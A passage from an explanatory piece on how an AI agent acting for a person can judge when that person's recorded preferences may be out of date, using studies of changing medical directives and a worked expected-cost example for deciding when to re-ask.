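| Treat a rule written after a bad experience as temporary | A ban on night flights after a terrible one | The study of 88 people after a hospital stay |
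| Ask twice before rewriting a line | The same flight question three weeks later | The arithmetic of stray answers, and patients who changed back |
| Answer cases before rereading the text | Five old test bookings with the answers hidden | Sharman and colleagues' study of false memories |
| Start with lines the principal was unsure about | "I think I prefer trains" | One study, in which patients with no clear preference about where to die changed most |
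| Review everything once a year | Every January | Convention |

The evidence on bereavement and illness is mixed but worth acting on. In Granada, illness and the death of a relative affected people's preferences. In the Dutch study, a loved one's death raised the odds that someone would amend their directive by about 30%, though hardly anyone reported wanting something different.

Expiry dates are harder to set. If people's preferences changed at a steady rate, the Granada results would imply that 60% of people still held the same preferences after five years, while Lou and colleagues' results would imply 92%. Neither figure is much evidence of how long preferences about hotels last.

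A principal can instead consider what an outdated line would cost. Suppose a line has a 10% chance of going out of date within a year. If it would then waste $2 on each of 50 grocery orders, the expected loss is 0.10 × 50 × $2 = $10, more than the $3 it costs to interrupt the principal with a question. For a line about an annual family flight, where a mistake would cost $20, the expected loss is only $2. The grocery line is therefore worth checking every year, while the agent can leave the flight line alone until there is more reason to doubt it.

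Refusals don't reliably need less frequent review than requests. Auriemma and colleagues found that people's decisions to forgo treatment were generally more stable than their decisions to receive it. But in one small study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who at first wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals.

The agent also needs to know what to do when a line expires. If it simply ignores the line, it will fall back on its defaults, which are probably a worse guide than an old preference. It should ask before relying on the line again. Strict limits should stay in force until the principal removes them, because an agent that shares a home address after a limit lapses can't take it back. For example:

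"My back is bad at the moment, so pay up to $100 for more legroom on flights over three hours. I wrote this in March 2026. After September, ask me before you use it. Never give a seller my home address; that rule has no end date."
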